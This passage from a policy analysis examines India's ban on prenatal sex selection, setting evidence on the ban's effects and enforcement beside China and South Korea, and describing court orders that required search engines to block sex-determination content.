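S. V. Subramanian and S. Selvaraj (2009) used five rounds of a national household survey to compare the odds of having a boy before and after the 1996 ban. They found no significant difference, according to Nandi and Deolalikar's summary. *Missing Girls in India*, the study of births at a Delhi hospital, reached a similar conclusion. The hospital's ratio was 855 in 1995 and 865 in 2005. Among second children whose elder sibling was a girl, the births most affected by sex selection, it rose only from 610 to 629. But the study covered one hospital, and the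 865 figure has a margin of error of about 50.

These studies compare India with its own past, so they can show that the ban didn't reverse the shortage of girls, but not whether it slowed the decline in the ratio of girls to boys. If the pressure towards sex selection was still growing, a flat ratio might be a modest success.

In *Is banning sex-selection the best approach for reducing prenatal discrimination?*, Das Gupta (2017) reports that Shreya Bhattacharjee (2016) concluded that Maharashtra's earlier ban had little impact. If Bhattacharjee is right, supporters of the national Act have to explain why it worked when a nearly identical state law did not. Das Gupta also mentions research which found that bans on sex-selective abortion in American states had little effect on births to Asian parents there.

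In 2015, Arindam Nandi studied the question again with a different survey, which recorded births instead of surviving children. He found that the ban raised the odds of a female birth by 1%. At a ratio of around 930 girls per 1,000 boys, that is about 9 more girls per 1,000 boys, fewer than the lowest significant estimate from the census.

### Which families the ban stopped

Rastogi and Sharma (2022), in *Unwanted daughters*, looked for the effect of India's ban in the families most likely to want a sex test. Parents in India seldom select the sex of their first child, so that child's sex is close to random. Parents whose first child is a girl are much more likely to use sex selection later. A ban that works should therefore raise the share of girls among later births in those families and make little difference in families that already have a son.

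The study used birth histories from a national survey of about 600,000 households and added a second comparison state, Jammu and Kashmir, which had no ban until 2002. This partly addresses the concern that a ban's effect may wear off, because a state without a ban has no earlier gains to lose. Dropping either comparison state left the results much the same, but Jammu and Kashmir is not a typical state because it was in armed conflict during the 1990s.

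After the ban, the chance that a later child was a girl rose by 2.5 percentage points in families with a first-born girl, relative to families with a first-born boy. That would be a large effect. If 46% of later births in families with a first-born girl had been girls, or 852 girls per 1,000 boys, that rise would bring the ratio to 942 per 1,000.

However, only 1.5 of the 2.5 points come from more girls in the families that started with a girl. The other point comes from fewer girls in the families that started with a boy, where the ban should have done little. Rastogi and Sharma treat that fall as a sign of what would have happened everywhere without the ban, but it was not statistically significant and may be noise. Across all second and later births, the ban's estimated effect was 0.3 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Because there are so few comparison states, the main result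 is only weakly significant under their strictest test (p = 0.07).

Among families with a first-born girl, the ban's clearest effect was on third children, born after the parents had already had two chances at a boy. Theory had predicted instead that a ban would mostly stop people who cared little about having a son. In the poorer 60% of households, the chance of a girl rose by between 2.8 and 6.7 percentage points, with the largest rise among the poorest. In the richest 40%, there was no detectable change.

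Rastogi and Sharma's explanation is that wealthier families could still pay for an illegal test at a private clinic. A poor couple with two daughters may want a son as much as a rich couple does, but they can't afford a doctor willing to break the law. This evidence suggests that the ban worked at least partly by making it more expensive to learn the sex of a fetus. A general-purpose model that read scans cheaply would remove that obstacle for the families the ban seems to have stopped, if they could get an image.

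### China's watch on second pregnancies

China outlawed sex-selective abortion in 1994, and in the 2000s it made what Das Gupta calls by far the most vigorous effort of any government to enforce such a ban. The programme, Care for Girls, began in 2003 as a pilot in one county in each of 24 provinces and went national in 2006.

Officials concentrated on women expecting a second child. Under the family planning rules, most couples who were allowed a second child already had a daughter, so they were under the most pressure to have a boy. Second births were also only about a quarter of all births, which made the job manageable. Local family planning workers monitored these women through their pregnancies. A private clinic caught helping with sex selection faced a fine and lost its equipment, while whoever reported it received a reward. Doctors in public hospitals could lose their jobs, and local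 officials faced sanctions for poor results. Couples who were allowed a second child lost permission to try again if they were caught selecting the sex.

The monitoring reduced the imbalance among second births, its target, from about 152 boys per 100 girls in the 2000 census to about 130 in the 2010 census. But over the same period, the ratio among first births, which had been close to normal, worsened sharply. Since nearly two-thirds of births in 2010 were first births, the overall ratio stayed at around 120 boys per 100 girls.

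Das Gupta concludes that parents moved sex selection to the first pregnancy to avoid being watched during the second. This is displacement within the family, and it shows that couples could still find someone to do the test despite the penalties. However, the evidence doesn't come from a controlled comparison. Some couples may have decided during those years to have only one child, which would have given them reason to select its sex whether or not anyone monitored second pregnancies. The overall sex ratio might also have got worse without the campaign.

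Even with this explanation, the Chinese case is strong evidence against the idea that India only needs to enforce its law more strictly. China employed large numbers of local workers to follow pregnancies, and the sex ratio among the monitored births was still far from normal. Extending the monitoring to first births would have required following most pregnancies in the country.

### South Korea's recovery

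South Korea is the country that supporters of bans would most like to claim as a success. In 1987 it banned tests to identify the sex of a fetus, and anyone who performed one faced up to three years in prison or a fine of up to $10,000. In 1990 the health ministry suspended the medical licences of eight doctors convicted of performing the tests, and newspapers and broadcasters covered the case widely. The government stepped up enforcement again in 1994. Das Gupta thinks a ban was much easier to enforce there than in China or India because South Korea is small and regulates its health sector tightly.

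The shortage of girls nevertheless grew for several years after 1987. Astrology contributed to it in 1990, a Year of the Horse, which many Koreans considered a bad year for a girl to be born. The ratio of girls to boys later recovered, and some researchers partly credited the restrictions. But in 2002 there were still only about 709 girls per 1,000 boys among third and later children. Parents who had kept trying for a son could evidently still get a test 15 years into the ban. They could also get abortions, which were illegal in most circumstances but very common, with an estimated 79 for every 100 live births in 2005.

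Meanwhile, in national surveys, the share of women who said they must have a son fell rapidly before the sex ratio began to recover. The economy had changed, with more people living in cities and fewer depending on a son. A 1989 family law reform gave daughters equal inheritance rights, and from the mid-1990s a government media campaign warned of a shortage of girls. Because all this happened while the ban was in force, nobody has managed to isolate the ban's contribution.

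In 2008 the Constitutional Court ruled that the ban violated the rights of parents and doctors. Das Gupta reports that the shortage of girls did not return, which suggests that by then the ban was no longer preventing one. But the ruling is a limited test of the ban's effect, because the legislature replaced the ban with a rule that let doctors tell parents the sex only from the 32nd week of pregnancy, long after most abortions take place. Parents had no legal right to learn the sex earlier until February 2024, when the court struck down that rule as well. Its majority noted that the preference for sons had declined.

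### The girls born under a ban

If a ban works, some girls are born to parents who would otherwise have aborted them. These parents may treat their daughters worse than their sons, or keep having children until they get a boy and so have less money for each child. Das Gupta reviews evidence of the same process in reverse from Taiwan, where fewer girls were born as sex-selective abortion spread, but excess deaths among the girls who were born fell sharply.

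Dasgupta and Sharma (2021), in *Can Legal Bans on Sex Detection Technology Reduce Gender Discrimination?*, measured the harm by comparing Indian girls with brothers born to the same mother, so lasting differences between families could not distort the result. They pooled four national surveys and looked at children born between 1985 and 2005. (Aparajita Dasgupta is not Monica Das Gupta, who wrote about China.)

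The ban is estimated to have raised girls' risk of dying, relative to their brothers, by 17–18% in the first month, 13–15% in the first year and 10–12% in the first five years. Among second and later children, girls' height and weight for their age also fell relative to boys', by about a sixth of a standard deviation. Measured differences in care were much smaller. For instance, girls' breastfeeding time fell by about 1% relative to boys'.

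Other studies differ on the size of the effect and on which children it reached. Nandi's 2015 study found no significant effect on girls' deaths in infancy, except for a small increase in one check that compared siblings. In a later article for a general audience, Dasgupta and Sharma put the rise in child mortality in families with a first-born girl at about 26%, while their earlier paper gave 11–15% for much the same comparison. The later article also reports higher mortality among boys in these families, and it attributes the rise more to family size than to discrimination. Parents who couldn't select a son had more children, who all had to share the family's resources.

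Nandi and Deolalikar counted surviving children in the census, so their estimate of 14 to 26 additional girls already accounts for any extra early deaths. The harm still means that a ban can bring the sex ratio closer to normal while making life worse for some of the girls it was meant to protect.

Rastogi and Sharma found a similar harm in education. Relative to boys, girls born under the ban were 2.3 percentage points less likely to finish grade 10, 3.5 points less likely to finish grade 12, and 3.2 points less likely to enter university. The gap appeared mainly in the poorer 60% of households, where the ban had also affected births most. These results are also weak under the strictest test, with p-values between 0.10 and 0.16.

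In this case boys' schooling rose and girls' schooling didn't keep up, though it didn't fall. Rastogi and Sharma think that once sons became harder to get, parents put more money into the sons they had. Something unrelated to the ban could also have helped boys in the newly covered states. The boys' gain is large when the only comparison state is Maharashtra but mostly disappears when it is Jammu and Kashmir, although the gap between boys and girls remains in both cases. Rastogi and Sharma also mention a study by other researchers that found an absolute rise in girls' education after the ban.

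The bans may also have harmed mothers. Women who have daughters their families did not want can be mistreated at home, and China's 2002 family planning law banned this mistreatment along with sex selection. In India, according to Das Gupta, fear of inspections has made some doctors reluctant to provide lawful scans and abortions, and the price of an abortion has reportedly gone up.

### Making parents want daughters

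Das Gupta argues that governments should try to reduce the demand for sons, since this would reduce sex selection without forcing unwanted births. Some of the evidence is encouraging. In rural India, the arrival of cable television reduced the preference for sons, perhaps because the programmes showed women living more independent lives. After a 1993 law reserved a third of seats on local councils for women, the gap in education between teenage girls and boys closed in places where women had been leaders. An early evaluation of rural pensions in China found a measurable effect on the sex ratio at birth, presumably because parents with a pension depend less on a son in old age.

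But measures aimed at demand can backfire too. Das Gupta cites research which found that equal inheritance rights in India improved daughters' schooling and made them more likely to inherit land. Rastogi and Sharma cite other research which found that inheritance reform also led to more abortions of female fetuses, perhaps because parents did not want family land to pass to a daughter's in-laws. Rastogi and Sharma also describe a state scheme that paid couples for having fewer children or more girls. It raised the share of boys, because couples who badly wanted a son could collect the money by having one boy and then stopping. Das Gupta is sceptical of such payments because compensating parents for a daughter implies that she is a burden.

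India's largest attempt to change attitudes is Beti Bachao Beti Padhao ("Save Girls, Educate Girls"), which the central government launched in January 2015. It started in 100 districts and added 61 more the following year. The campaign used radio jingles, television, text messages and travelling exhibitions to promote the value of daughters. In one survey of 14 states, nearly 88% of respondents had heard of it.

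Dasgupta and Sharma tested whether the campaign reduced the harms they had attributed to the ban. In families with a first-born girl, fewer babies died in the first month, and young children's height and weight improved. Among second and later children under two, mothers breastfed girls for longer relative to boys. However, the campaign had no significant effect on the overall gap in deaths between girls and boys, or on the share of girls born. Their data covered at most 18 months after the launch, and attitudes could hardly have changed much by then. The programme also tightened enforcement of the PCPNDT Act, including through sting operations, so any benefit can't be attributed to the publicity alone.

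### India's sex ratio since 2015

The official sex ratio at birth has risen in every period since 2015–17. These are three-year averages from the census office's sample survey, as Karol gives them, in girls per 1,000 boys:

| Period | Rural | Urban | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–17 | 898 | 890 | 896 |
| 2016–18 | 900 | 897 | 899 |
| 2017–19 | 904 | 906 | 904 |
| 2018–20 | 907 | 910 | 907 |
| 2019–21 | 912 | 918 | 913 |
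| 2022–24 | 914 | 928 | 918 |

In seven years, the overall sex ratio has closed about two-fifths of the gap between its earlier level and the normal 950 girls per 1,000 boys. Karol credits enforcement and efforts to raise awareness, and lists more than a dozen government schemes for girls and women, including savings accounts and rewards of up to 50,000 rupees for people who report illegal clinics.

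Researchers can't separate these causes the way Nandi and Deolalikar tried to for the 1990s, because every state has had a ban since the early 2000s and there are none without one to compare against. The ban had been in force for about 20 years when this series begins, so it can't by itself explain why the ratio rose after 2015. Stricter enforcement might, but the national campaign that began that year combined enforcement with publicity.

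Family size also affects the sex ratio. India's fertility rate has fallen to 1.9 children per woman, according to a report in the Hindi newspaper Jansatta on the latest official figures. Smaller families increase the pressure to select a son, but fewer couples have a third child, where the shortage of girls was worst. The average sex ratio could therefore improve even if couples behaved the same way at each birth.

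NDTV's *India Sees Rise In Girl Births* (2026) reports that the gains have been clearest among second and later children. Rastogi and Sharma also found the ban's effect among later births, but a weaker preference for sons would show up there first too, because parents do most of their selecting in later pregnancies. The difference between urban and rural areas is more informative. Since 2015–17 the urban ratio has risen by 38 and the rural ratio by 16. In the 1990s the ban seemed to work mainly on poorer families, who could not pay to get round it, and the evidence for an effect was stronger in villages than in towns. If the same mechanism were behind the recent rise, we would expect the rural ratio to have risen more than the urban one.

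## What enforcement records and field investigations show

Birth statistics can suggest whether the PCPNDT Act changed the number of girls born, but court records, surveys of doctors and undercover operations are better evidence of how families got round it. These sources show that officials seldom prove that anyone disclosed a fetus's sex, and that much of the enforcement has shifted to paperwork.

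### 617 convictions in 25 years

In December 2021, the parliamentary Committee on Empowerment of Women reported that 25 years of enforcing the Act had led to only 617 convictions out of 3,158 court cases. These are the most widely repeated figures on the Act, and they seem to imply that about one case in five ends in a conviction. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Fifth Report of Parliamentary Committee on Empowerment of Women* (2022), a letter asking states to improve their conviction rates, quotes the finding, and Mishra and Jain give the same numbers.

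That misreads the 3,158, which the committee's table lists as cases still under way in December 2020, excluding those the courts had already decided. Rajya Sabha's *Sex determination tests* (2020), a written answer from the health ministry to the upper house of parliament, has more complete figures. By March 2020 the authorities had filed 4,641 cases, of which the courts had closed 1,534, with 607 convictions. If each conviction came from a separate case, about 40% of the closed cases ended in one. Two-thirds of the cases filed were still pending.

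So the courts are slow, but not especially lenient with the cases they finish. Few cases reach them, though. The total works out at about 190 a year, in a country that had 71,096 registered clinics and laboratories at the end of 2020. The committee's table also shows how unevenly the states enforce the Act:

| State | Registered facilities | Ongoing cases | Convictions | Medical licences suspended or cancelled |
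|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajasthan | 3,615 | 753 | 153 | 22 |
| Maharashtra | 9,933 | 604 | 109 | 76 |
| Tamil Nadu | 7,626 | 147 | 109 | 2 |
| Haryana | 2,458 | 353 | 93 | 22 |
| Uttar Pradesh | 6,989 | 184 | 20 | 1 |
| West Bengal | 3,791 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Kerala | 1,737 | none listed | 0 | 0 |
| Chhattisgarh | 745 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| All India | 71,096 | 3,158 | 617 | 145 |

The first four states account for three-quarters of the convictions. Eighteen of the 36 states and territories had no convictions, but six of those had cases under way. The committee's statement that all 18 had no cases or convictions is therefore also slightly inaccurate.

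The conviction counts in the table can't measure how common sex selection is, because they depend on how hard people look for offenders as well as on how many there are to find. Rajasthan has the most convictions, probably in part because an activist group there has run sting operations for two decades. Kerala and Chhattisgarh had none, but they may have had few offenders to catch, since they were also the only states with a normal sex ratio at birth in the official survey for 2016–18.

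Trends are just as hard to interpret. ThePrint's *145 doctors have lost licences since 1994 ban on pre-natal sex selection* reports that total convictions rose from 271 in 2015 to 713 in 2023. The increase could reflect more offending, better enforcement, or courts reaching old cases. State figures in the Ministry of Health and Family Welfare's *Pre-Conception and Pre-Natal Diagnostic Techniques Act* (2024) add up to 615 new cases and 82 convictions over roughly three years. Rajasthan accounted for 158 of the cases and three of the convictions, although it has had special courts for such cases in every district since 2015.

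### What an offender risks

Bhalotra and Cochrane (2010), whose work Dasgupta and Sharma cite, estimated that Indian parents aborted 480,000 girls a year between 1995 and 2005 because of their sex. Comparing this with the convictions gives a rough idea of the odds:

617 convictions ÷ 25 years ≈ 25 convictions a year

480,000 abortions ÷ 25 convictions ≈ 19,000 abortions per conviction

If every convicted person paid 10,000 rupees, the maximum fine for a doctor's first offence, the fines would average about half a rupee per abortion.

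This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. The number of abortions is inferred from birth data and covers the first decade of the ban, while the convictions run to 2020. Most of the convictions came after 2015, so a conviction was probably even less likely in that first decade. Convictions later became more frequent, at about 55 a year between 2015 and 2023, or one for every 8,700 abortions if the number of abortions stayed the same. But some convictions were for bad record-keeping, so fewer were for actual sex tests than these figures suggest.

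The odds per abortion also understate the risk to a doctor, because a doctor who sells sex tests sells many of them. Suppose that half of all tests find a boy and that each dishonest doctor does 200 tests a year. Then 480,000 abortions a year would imply 960,000 tests and 4,800 such doctors. With 25 convictions a year, one in 192 of them would be convicted each year, or about 10% over a 20-year career. That risk might well worry a doctor, but the fine would not, since 4,000 tests over that career would bring in 40 million rupees at 10,000 rupees each.

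Varsha Deshpande, a lawyer who has exposed many illegal operations, told Mishra and Jain that a test can cost as little as 5,000 rupees in rural areas and as much as 200,000 in cities. The highest price is 20 times the maximum fine for a first offence, so only prison or the loss of a licence could outweigh the income from such tests.

Yet doctors rarely lose their licences. By December 2020 the medical councils had suspended or cancelled 145 licences, fewer than one for every four convictions. Some of the people convicted were presumably clinic owners, staff or relatives without medical licences. But Maharashtra and Tamil Nadu each had 109 convictions, and doctors lost 76 licences in Maharashtra and two in Tamil Nadu. Differences in how the authorities and councils behave are more likely to explain such a large gap than differences in who the offenders were. Even in Maharashtra the councils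 can be slow. Medical Dialogues' *PCPNDT Violations* reports that disciplinary action against 34 practitioners was still pending with the councils when state officials reviewed the cases.

Officials seal sonography machines, which does not require a trial, much more often than they secure convictions. Gujarat Samachar's *Gujarat seals 974 sonography machines in two years over illegal sex determination* (2026) reports far more sealings than the state's 25 convictions up to 2020. Sealing a machine also costs a clinic its lawful income, so it may well deter doctors more than the fine does. The ratio of one conviction to 19,000 abortions does not account for these sealings or any deterrent effect they have.

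Officials inspect registered facilities less often than the required once every 90 days. According to the government's reply in the Committee on Empowerment of Women's *Empowerment of Women Through Education* (2022), officials inspected 239,544 premises in the four years to March 2020. With about 71,000 facilities, that is an average of one visit to each about every 14 months.

### Blue ink for a boy

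Mishra and Jain describe a family who paid 25,000 rupees to learn the sex of a fetus, which the doctor revealed through the colour of a pen. Shabiya (not her real name), a 28-year-old from Uttar Pradesh, went to a scanning centre with her husband and in-laws for what they called a routine check-up. The doctor told her to pray that the report would be in blue ink and not red. After the scan the doctor said, "Congratulations, I am using a blue pen." Shabiya understood that the fetus was a boy only when she saw her husband's relief.

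Anandi Kale, an activist in Maharashtra who has posed as a pregnant customer, met a doctor who wrote "100 per cent" on her hand, which meant a boy, while anything less would have meant a girl.

The Act's ban covers signs as well as words, so these codes are plainly illegal, but their use is very hard to prove. A doctor can use them in a registered clinic, on a registered machine, during a scan the woman needs anyway, and then fill in Form F correctly. Even a recording of Shabiya's appointment would have captured little more than a remark about pens. The health ministry counted 94 new cases of communicating fetal sex nationwide in 2017–18, 114 in 2018–19 and 30 in 2019–20.

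In these cases a skilled, licensed professional takes money to disclose what the law relied on them to withhold. A general-purpose model would change this kind of offence mainly by making the doctor's signal unnecessary. If the doctor handed over a suitable image and the model could read it, the family could learn the fetus's sex at home, and the doctor could truthfully say that nobody in the clinic had disclosed it.

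### Vans, sheds and decoys

Neither the parents nor the person performing an illegal sex test is likely to complain, so the usual way to catch one is to send in a decoy. Manisha, another woman in Mishra and Jain's investigation, was two and a half months pregnant and already had a daughter, which made her a likely customer, when an agent in Rajasthan offered her a test. She and her husband agreed to pay 10,000 rupees, but they were working with an activist group and the police. The agent's associates took her deep into the desert, where a radiologist scanned her in the back of a van. He told her it was a girl and asked whether she wanted an abortion immediately. The police arrived as planned and arrested him and his accomplices.

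Decoy operations produce the witness that other cases lack, but she has to be pregnant, go somewhere potentially dangerous, and stand by her evidence for years. Women who had taken part told Mishra and Jain that people linked to the accused still call them, pressing them to withdraw their complaints or offering bribes. Delhi pays pregnant decoys up to 150,000 rupees, according to the list of government schemes in the *Dr. Ramesh* judgment.

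The parliamentary committee wrote that decoys were effective because all 15 states where the sex ratio at birth had improved had used them successfully. But six of the 15 are missing from the list of states running decoy and informer schemes in the government's reply a few months later, and two of those six were still setting theirs up. Decoys clearly catch offenders, but this comparison can't show that they change the sex ratio.

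The radiologist in the van used a second-hand machine in the desert, but he also had a registered ultrasound centre in Jaipur, the state capital. Sumathi BG, an activist in Bangalore, says this is common across India. Sellers rarely register refurbished machines, and a doctor with one registered machine may rent out a second, portable one. The register lists the address of a doctor's official clinic, so it does little to help officials find illegal scans done elsewhere.

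Other operators have no medical licence. In Mandya, a district of Karnataka with one of the state's lowest sex ratios, unqualified practitioners set up portable scanning machines in sheds where workers make jaggery, an unrefined sugar. Agents brought in customers from far away. Police broke up the group in 2023 and concluded that it had carried out hundreds of illegal abortions. Another group appeared within months, and investigators uncovered more in 2025. The police could not find out where the scanning machine had come from.

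Basic portable equipment costs about 200,000 rupees, which an operator could recover with 20 tests at the price Manisha agreed to pay. Officials have had instructions since 2014 to monitor sales of portable, bought-back and scrap machines and to search for unregistered ones. But the health ministry told the committee that over three years the states reported just 184 complaints about unregistered doctors operating ultrasound machines.

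Some of these businesses are frauds. Rajan Chaudhary, whose group organised the desert operation, said that the radiologist's machine did not fully work and that he was "deceiving people for easy money". Manisha's pregnancy also seems to have been too early for the test, which is possible only from around four months, according to the government's handbook. Elsewhere, agents show families a recorded video of another fetus. An operator who also sells abortions earns more by announcing a girl, so some of these families may have aborted boys.

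This suggests that AI could matter more to an unqualified operator in a shed than to a radiologist in a clinic, who can already read a scan. The operator may have a machine and customers but lack that skill. A reliable model could supply it and turn a fraudulent test into a real one.

### Tests that need no scan

A laboratory can also find the sex of a fetus from the mother's blood. Fragments of DNA from the placenta circulate in her bloodstream, and the laboratory looks for sequences from the Y chromosome, which only males normally have. The fetus is probably a boy if the laboratory finds them, and probably a girl if the sample contains enough fetal DNA but none of these sequences. The test can show the sex from around the tenth week of pregnancy or earlier, well before ultrasound can, and it doesn't require a scanning machine or anyone who can read an image.

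The PCPNDT Act covers this method, because its definition of prenatal diagnostic procedures includes taking blood from a woman to send to a genetic laboratory or clinic for such an analysis. An Indian laboratory also needs registration and can lose it, but Indian officials can't inspect a laboratory abroad or take away its licence. They could still prosecute whoever drew the blood or asked for the test, but they would first have to find out about it, and a blood sample is much easier to hide than a van with an ultrasound machine.

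It is unclear how widely Indian families use this route. The undercover cases above all involved ultrasound, and the national case totals do not distinguish between methods. The health ministry did tell the parliamentary committee that new techniques were making sex determination more accessible and affordable. If blood tests become common, controls on scans and any restriction on AI models that read them will matter less.

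### Why officials check the forms

UNFPA (2014), the United Nations population agency, says convictions are few because sex selection happens within the doctor-client relationship. The health ministry gave the parliamentary committee much the same reason. According to *PCPNDT Act Implementation Poor in Several States, says Govt Report* (savita, 2017), a government report also listed out-of-court settlements as a reason.

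Checking forms avoids most of these difficulties. An inspector can read them without anyone's cooperation. The Act presumes a breach when a record is faulty, so a blank space is enough to start a prosecution.

Two Supreme Court of India judges defended this approach in *Dr. Ramesh versus State of Maharashtra & Anr* (2026). Ramesh had called the errors in his forms inadvertent. He had also argued in the lower courts that the hospital's staff were responsible for the records and that the official who brought the case had no authority to do so. The judges relied mainly on the Court's 2019 ruling against the gynaecologists' federation, in which it called poor record-keeping a "springboard for commission of offence of foeticide, not just a clerical error". They acknowledged that the sex ratio had improved but thought it still too low to justify relaxing the law.

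They decided only whether a magistrate had been right to let the case proceed, not whether Ramesh had revealed the sex of any fetus. Ramesh can still try to rebut the presumption at trial.

The Court's reasoning supports requiring clinics to keep records more strongly than it supports treating a mistake in them as evidence of a sex test. Shabiya's doctor could have filled in every box. A clinic that sells sex tests has more reason than an honest one to keep its forms tidy, so inspections may find careless doctors more readily than corrupt ones. The judgment cites no data on whether clinics with faulty forms disclose fetal sex more often. The rule is more convincing when a form is missing altogether, because a doctor who hides a scan by not recording it commits an offence that an inspector can prove without knowing what was said during the appointment.

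Doctors object that the law punishes clerical errors as crimes, and it sometimes does. Court Book's *Punjab & Haryana High Court Upholds Conviction of Ultrasound Clinic Owner* describes a case in which the court upheld a woman's conviction for deficient Form F records. When Maharashtra considered using its organised-crime law against repeat offenders, a doctors' body objected, partly because some cases under the Act arise from documentation lapses.

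The parliamentary committee's chairperson, speaking as a doctor, said some doctors are so afraid of prosecution over a mistake in a form that they avoid registering and do scans illegally. If she is right, strict rules on forms are leading some doctors to do scans without filing any forms. A health ministry official replied that 18 states had moved the form online and that the ministry was training officials not to misuse the Act to harass doctors.

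In 2006, Dhaduk, Parmar and colleagues approached all 51 obstetricians and radiologists in Jamnagar, a city in Gujarat, for *A Study on Doctors' Perspective on PNDT Act* (2009). Of the 34 who took part, 19 said their forms were genuine and correct, 14 were not sure, and one said the information was absolutely false. People sometimes cite this survey as showing that only 56% of doctors said they filled in the forms truthfully.

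The survey is 20 years old and far too small to describe India's doctors. It also doesn't show that 44% of those surveyed lied, since a doctor who is "not sure" may have no way of checking what a patient says about her address or her children. But an interviewer was asking the doctors about a possible crime, and a third of those approached declined to take part, so the true rate of false forms may have been higher than one in 34. If so many doctors can't vouch for their own forms, the forms are a weak basis for deciding who broke the law.

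All but one of the 34 doctors said that patients or their families asked for the sex of the fetus, and 29 complained of excessive clerical work. Most did not think the penalties were very heavy, although the paper's discussion section states the opposite. Twenty-five wanted the law to punish the patient and the family as well as the doctor.

In 2010 the district of Kolhapur, in Maharashtra, attached a recording device called a "silent observer" to every registered ultrasound machine so that officials could review the images. *Ultrasound in rural India* (Phutke, Laux and colleagues, 2018) reports that each device cost 395,000 rupees and that clinics could easily detach it or leave out important details. The devices made no difference to the sex ratio at birth, though the trial was too short to prove much. Even when an image suggests that a doctor was looking for the sex of the fetus, it doesn't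 show what the doctor told the family.

### The cost to other patients

Besides scanning pregnancies, doctors use ultrasound to find blood clots in the leg, check a failing heart, look for internal injuries and guide a needle into a vein. The PCPNDT Act's controls affect much of this work too, because the same machine may be able to show a fetus.

Phutke and colleagues, some of whom work in rural Chhattisgarh, argue that poor villagers are harmed most. Radiologists' degrees qualify them to scan, but other doctors generally need a six-month course, which few in rural practice are able to attend. Radiologists mostly work in cities and larger towns, so many village health centres can't legally keep a machine. Their patients have to travel for a scan, pay for it and wait longer for a diagnosis. Phutke and colleagues call this almost a "poverty tax", but concede that the arrangement makes regulators'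 work easier by leaving far fewer places to watch.

They also acknowledge that nobody has studied the effect extensively. Even without the Act, rural India would be short of radiologists and some health centres would have no machine. But Chhattisgarh, their own state, had the highest sex ratio at birth in India in 2016–18, at 958 girls per 1,000 boys, so its patients put up with the restrictions to prevent something that seems to be rare there.

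Tabaie found similar problems in city hospitals. In early 2016, researchers surveyed a senior anaesthesiologist at each of eight teaching hospitals in Punjab. Anaesthesiologists use ultrasound to see where a needle is going when they numb a nerve. Only two of the eight departments had the certification their staff needed to use it. One more had a machine but no certification, and the other five had no machine in their operating theatres. One doctor said the registration process had delayed a purchase by nearly two years. The sample is small, and without figures from before the Act it is hard to say how many departments would otherwise have bought a machine. Unlike Chhattisgarh, Punjab did stand to gain something from the controls, because it has a severe shortage of girls.

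Narrower rules are possible. Ophthalmologists already have an exemption, probably because the probe they use on an eye can't show a fetus, and courts have granted some exemptions to cardiologists and anaesthesiologists. Phutke and colleagues propose loosening the rules further by shortening the training course and letting radiologists supervise machines in rural clinics remotely. In return, every machine would store its images where the operator could not delete them, and regulators would check a random selection. They admit this would do nothing about unregistered machines.

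## Court orders and laws that place the duty on technology companies

By the 2000s, a family that wanted an illegal sex test could use a search engine to look for someone to perform it. In 2008 Sabu Mathew George, the researcher who had joined CEHAT's petition eight years earlier, went back to the Supreme Court to seek government action against Google, Yahoo and Microsoft. Section 22 of the PCPNDT Act forbids advertising sex determination or sex selection "in any form, including internet", and George argued that the companies were breaking it by showing advertisements and websites that promoted both.

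The case lasted nine years. It required the search engines to withhold information, although none of them had a licence the state could revoke.

### Forty-two search terms

In 2016 the government sent the companies seven questions about what they were prepared to do. The Supreme Court of India's order of 19 September in *Sabu Mathew George vs Union Of India And Ors* (2016) reproduces their answers. All three said they obeyed section 22, but they read it narrowly. Google thought it covered only commercial advertisements, not "search results, videos, blogs or images". Microsoft took much the same view of anything its algorithms gathered automatically.

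The companies agreed to show a warning above the results when somebody in India searched for certain terms, and to stop autocomplete from suggesting those terms. They refused to put an earlier order of the Court on their home pages. Microsoft said that this would spoil the design of Bing's page and worry users for no reason.

That month the Indian news site Scroll reported that the companies were blocking 22 terms, among them "sex determination". The government's lawyer, the Solicitor General, then gave the Court a list of 42 entries, including "Gender selection kits", "Sex determination using scanner" and "Early Gender Test". He told the judges that anyone who searched for one of these would get a warning and no results. The Court called this the "doctrine of auto block" and ordered the companies to apply it, within a reasonable time, to these entries and any other wording that led to forbidden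 material.

The Solicitor General described measures that went further than most of what the companies had promised in writing. If a search engine stops suggesting a phrase, a user who types it in full still gets the results. Google said it had already blocked the government's earlier terms, but did not specify in its reply whether it had removed the results or only the suggestions.

The list was also crude. One entry was "Prenatal diagnostic", which a woman might type because she is worried about Down's syndrome. George's lawyer, Sanjay Parikh, found a page on sex determination by searching for "Medical Tourism In India", a phrase that nobody could reasonably ban. The companies' lawyers replied that the phrase was innocent and blamed whoever wrote the page.

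Yahoo India said it could answer for its Indian site but not for yahoo.com, which an American company ran under American law, or for DuckDuckGo, an independent American search engine. Anyone in India could presumably use either instead.

### Waiting for notice

The companies mainly argued that they could remove material only after somebody pointed it out, and a recent precedent supported them. CYRILLA's *Sabu Mathew George v. Union of India*, an entry in a database of digital rights cases, says the auto-block order directly contradicted *Shreya Singhal*, the Supreme Court's 2015 decision on when internet companies must take material down. Under that decision, a company must act when a court or a government agency tells it to, but it doesn't have to judge for itself what is lawful. The usual reason for such a rule is that a company that fears punishment will remove too much.

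The judges rejected the argument in September 2016 and told the companies to set up their own procedures. Chief Justice Dipak Misra recounts the later orders in *Dr. Sabu Mathew George Versus Union of India and others*, the final judgment of December 2017. In November 2016 the Court ordered the government to create a national agency to take complaints from the public. The agency would pass each complaint to the search engine, which then had 36 hours to delete the material. The government supplied an email address and the telephone numbers of two medical officers as the contact details. In February 2017 the Court ordered each company to appoint an "In-House Expert Body", which had to delete whatever it thought violated section 22 and ask the agency when in doubt.

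So the companies had to act whether or not they had been notified. Parikh argued that they were able to act without notice. According to a document he submitted to the Court, Google rejected more than 428 million advertisements in 2014, mostly through its own systems and not because of complaints. Over seven million of these were from pharmacies without proper accreditation.

This is good evidence that Google could have screened advertisements for sex tests, but weaker evidence that it could have screened search results. An advertiser has an account with Google, submits each advertisement and pays for it, whereas a search engine collects pages from people who may not know it exists.

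By April 2017 the Court had softened its position somewhat. It recorded the companies' promise to block anything officials reported, and said people remained free to search for "Medical Tourism In India" as long as the content did not defeat section 22. In its final judgment, the Court left the technical question to the companies, the agency and a committee of experts. It ordered them to meet within six weeks and find a "solution", and said it had no opinion on what that should be.

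The Court also left open how much section 22 covers. In an affidavit, the government read the section far more widely than Google did, as applying to any message "which results in determination/selection of sex by any means". The Court repeated that reading in its order of November 2016 and heard argument on the question, but never gave a reasoned ruling. The difference matters a great deal for an AI company, because a chatbot's answer about a scan is hardly a commercial advertisement but could easily be such a message.

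### Lawful information and missing results

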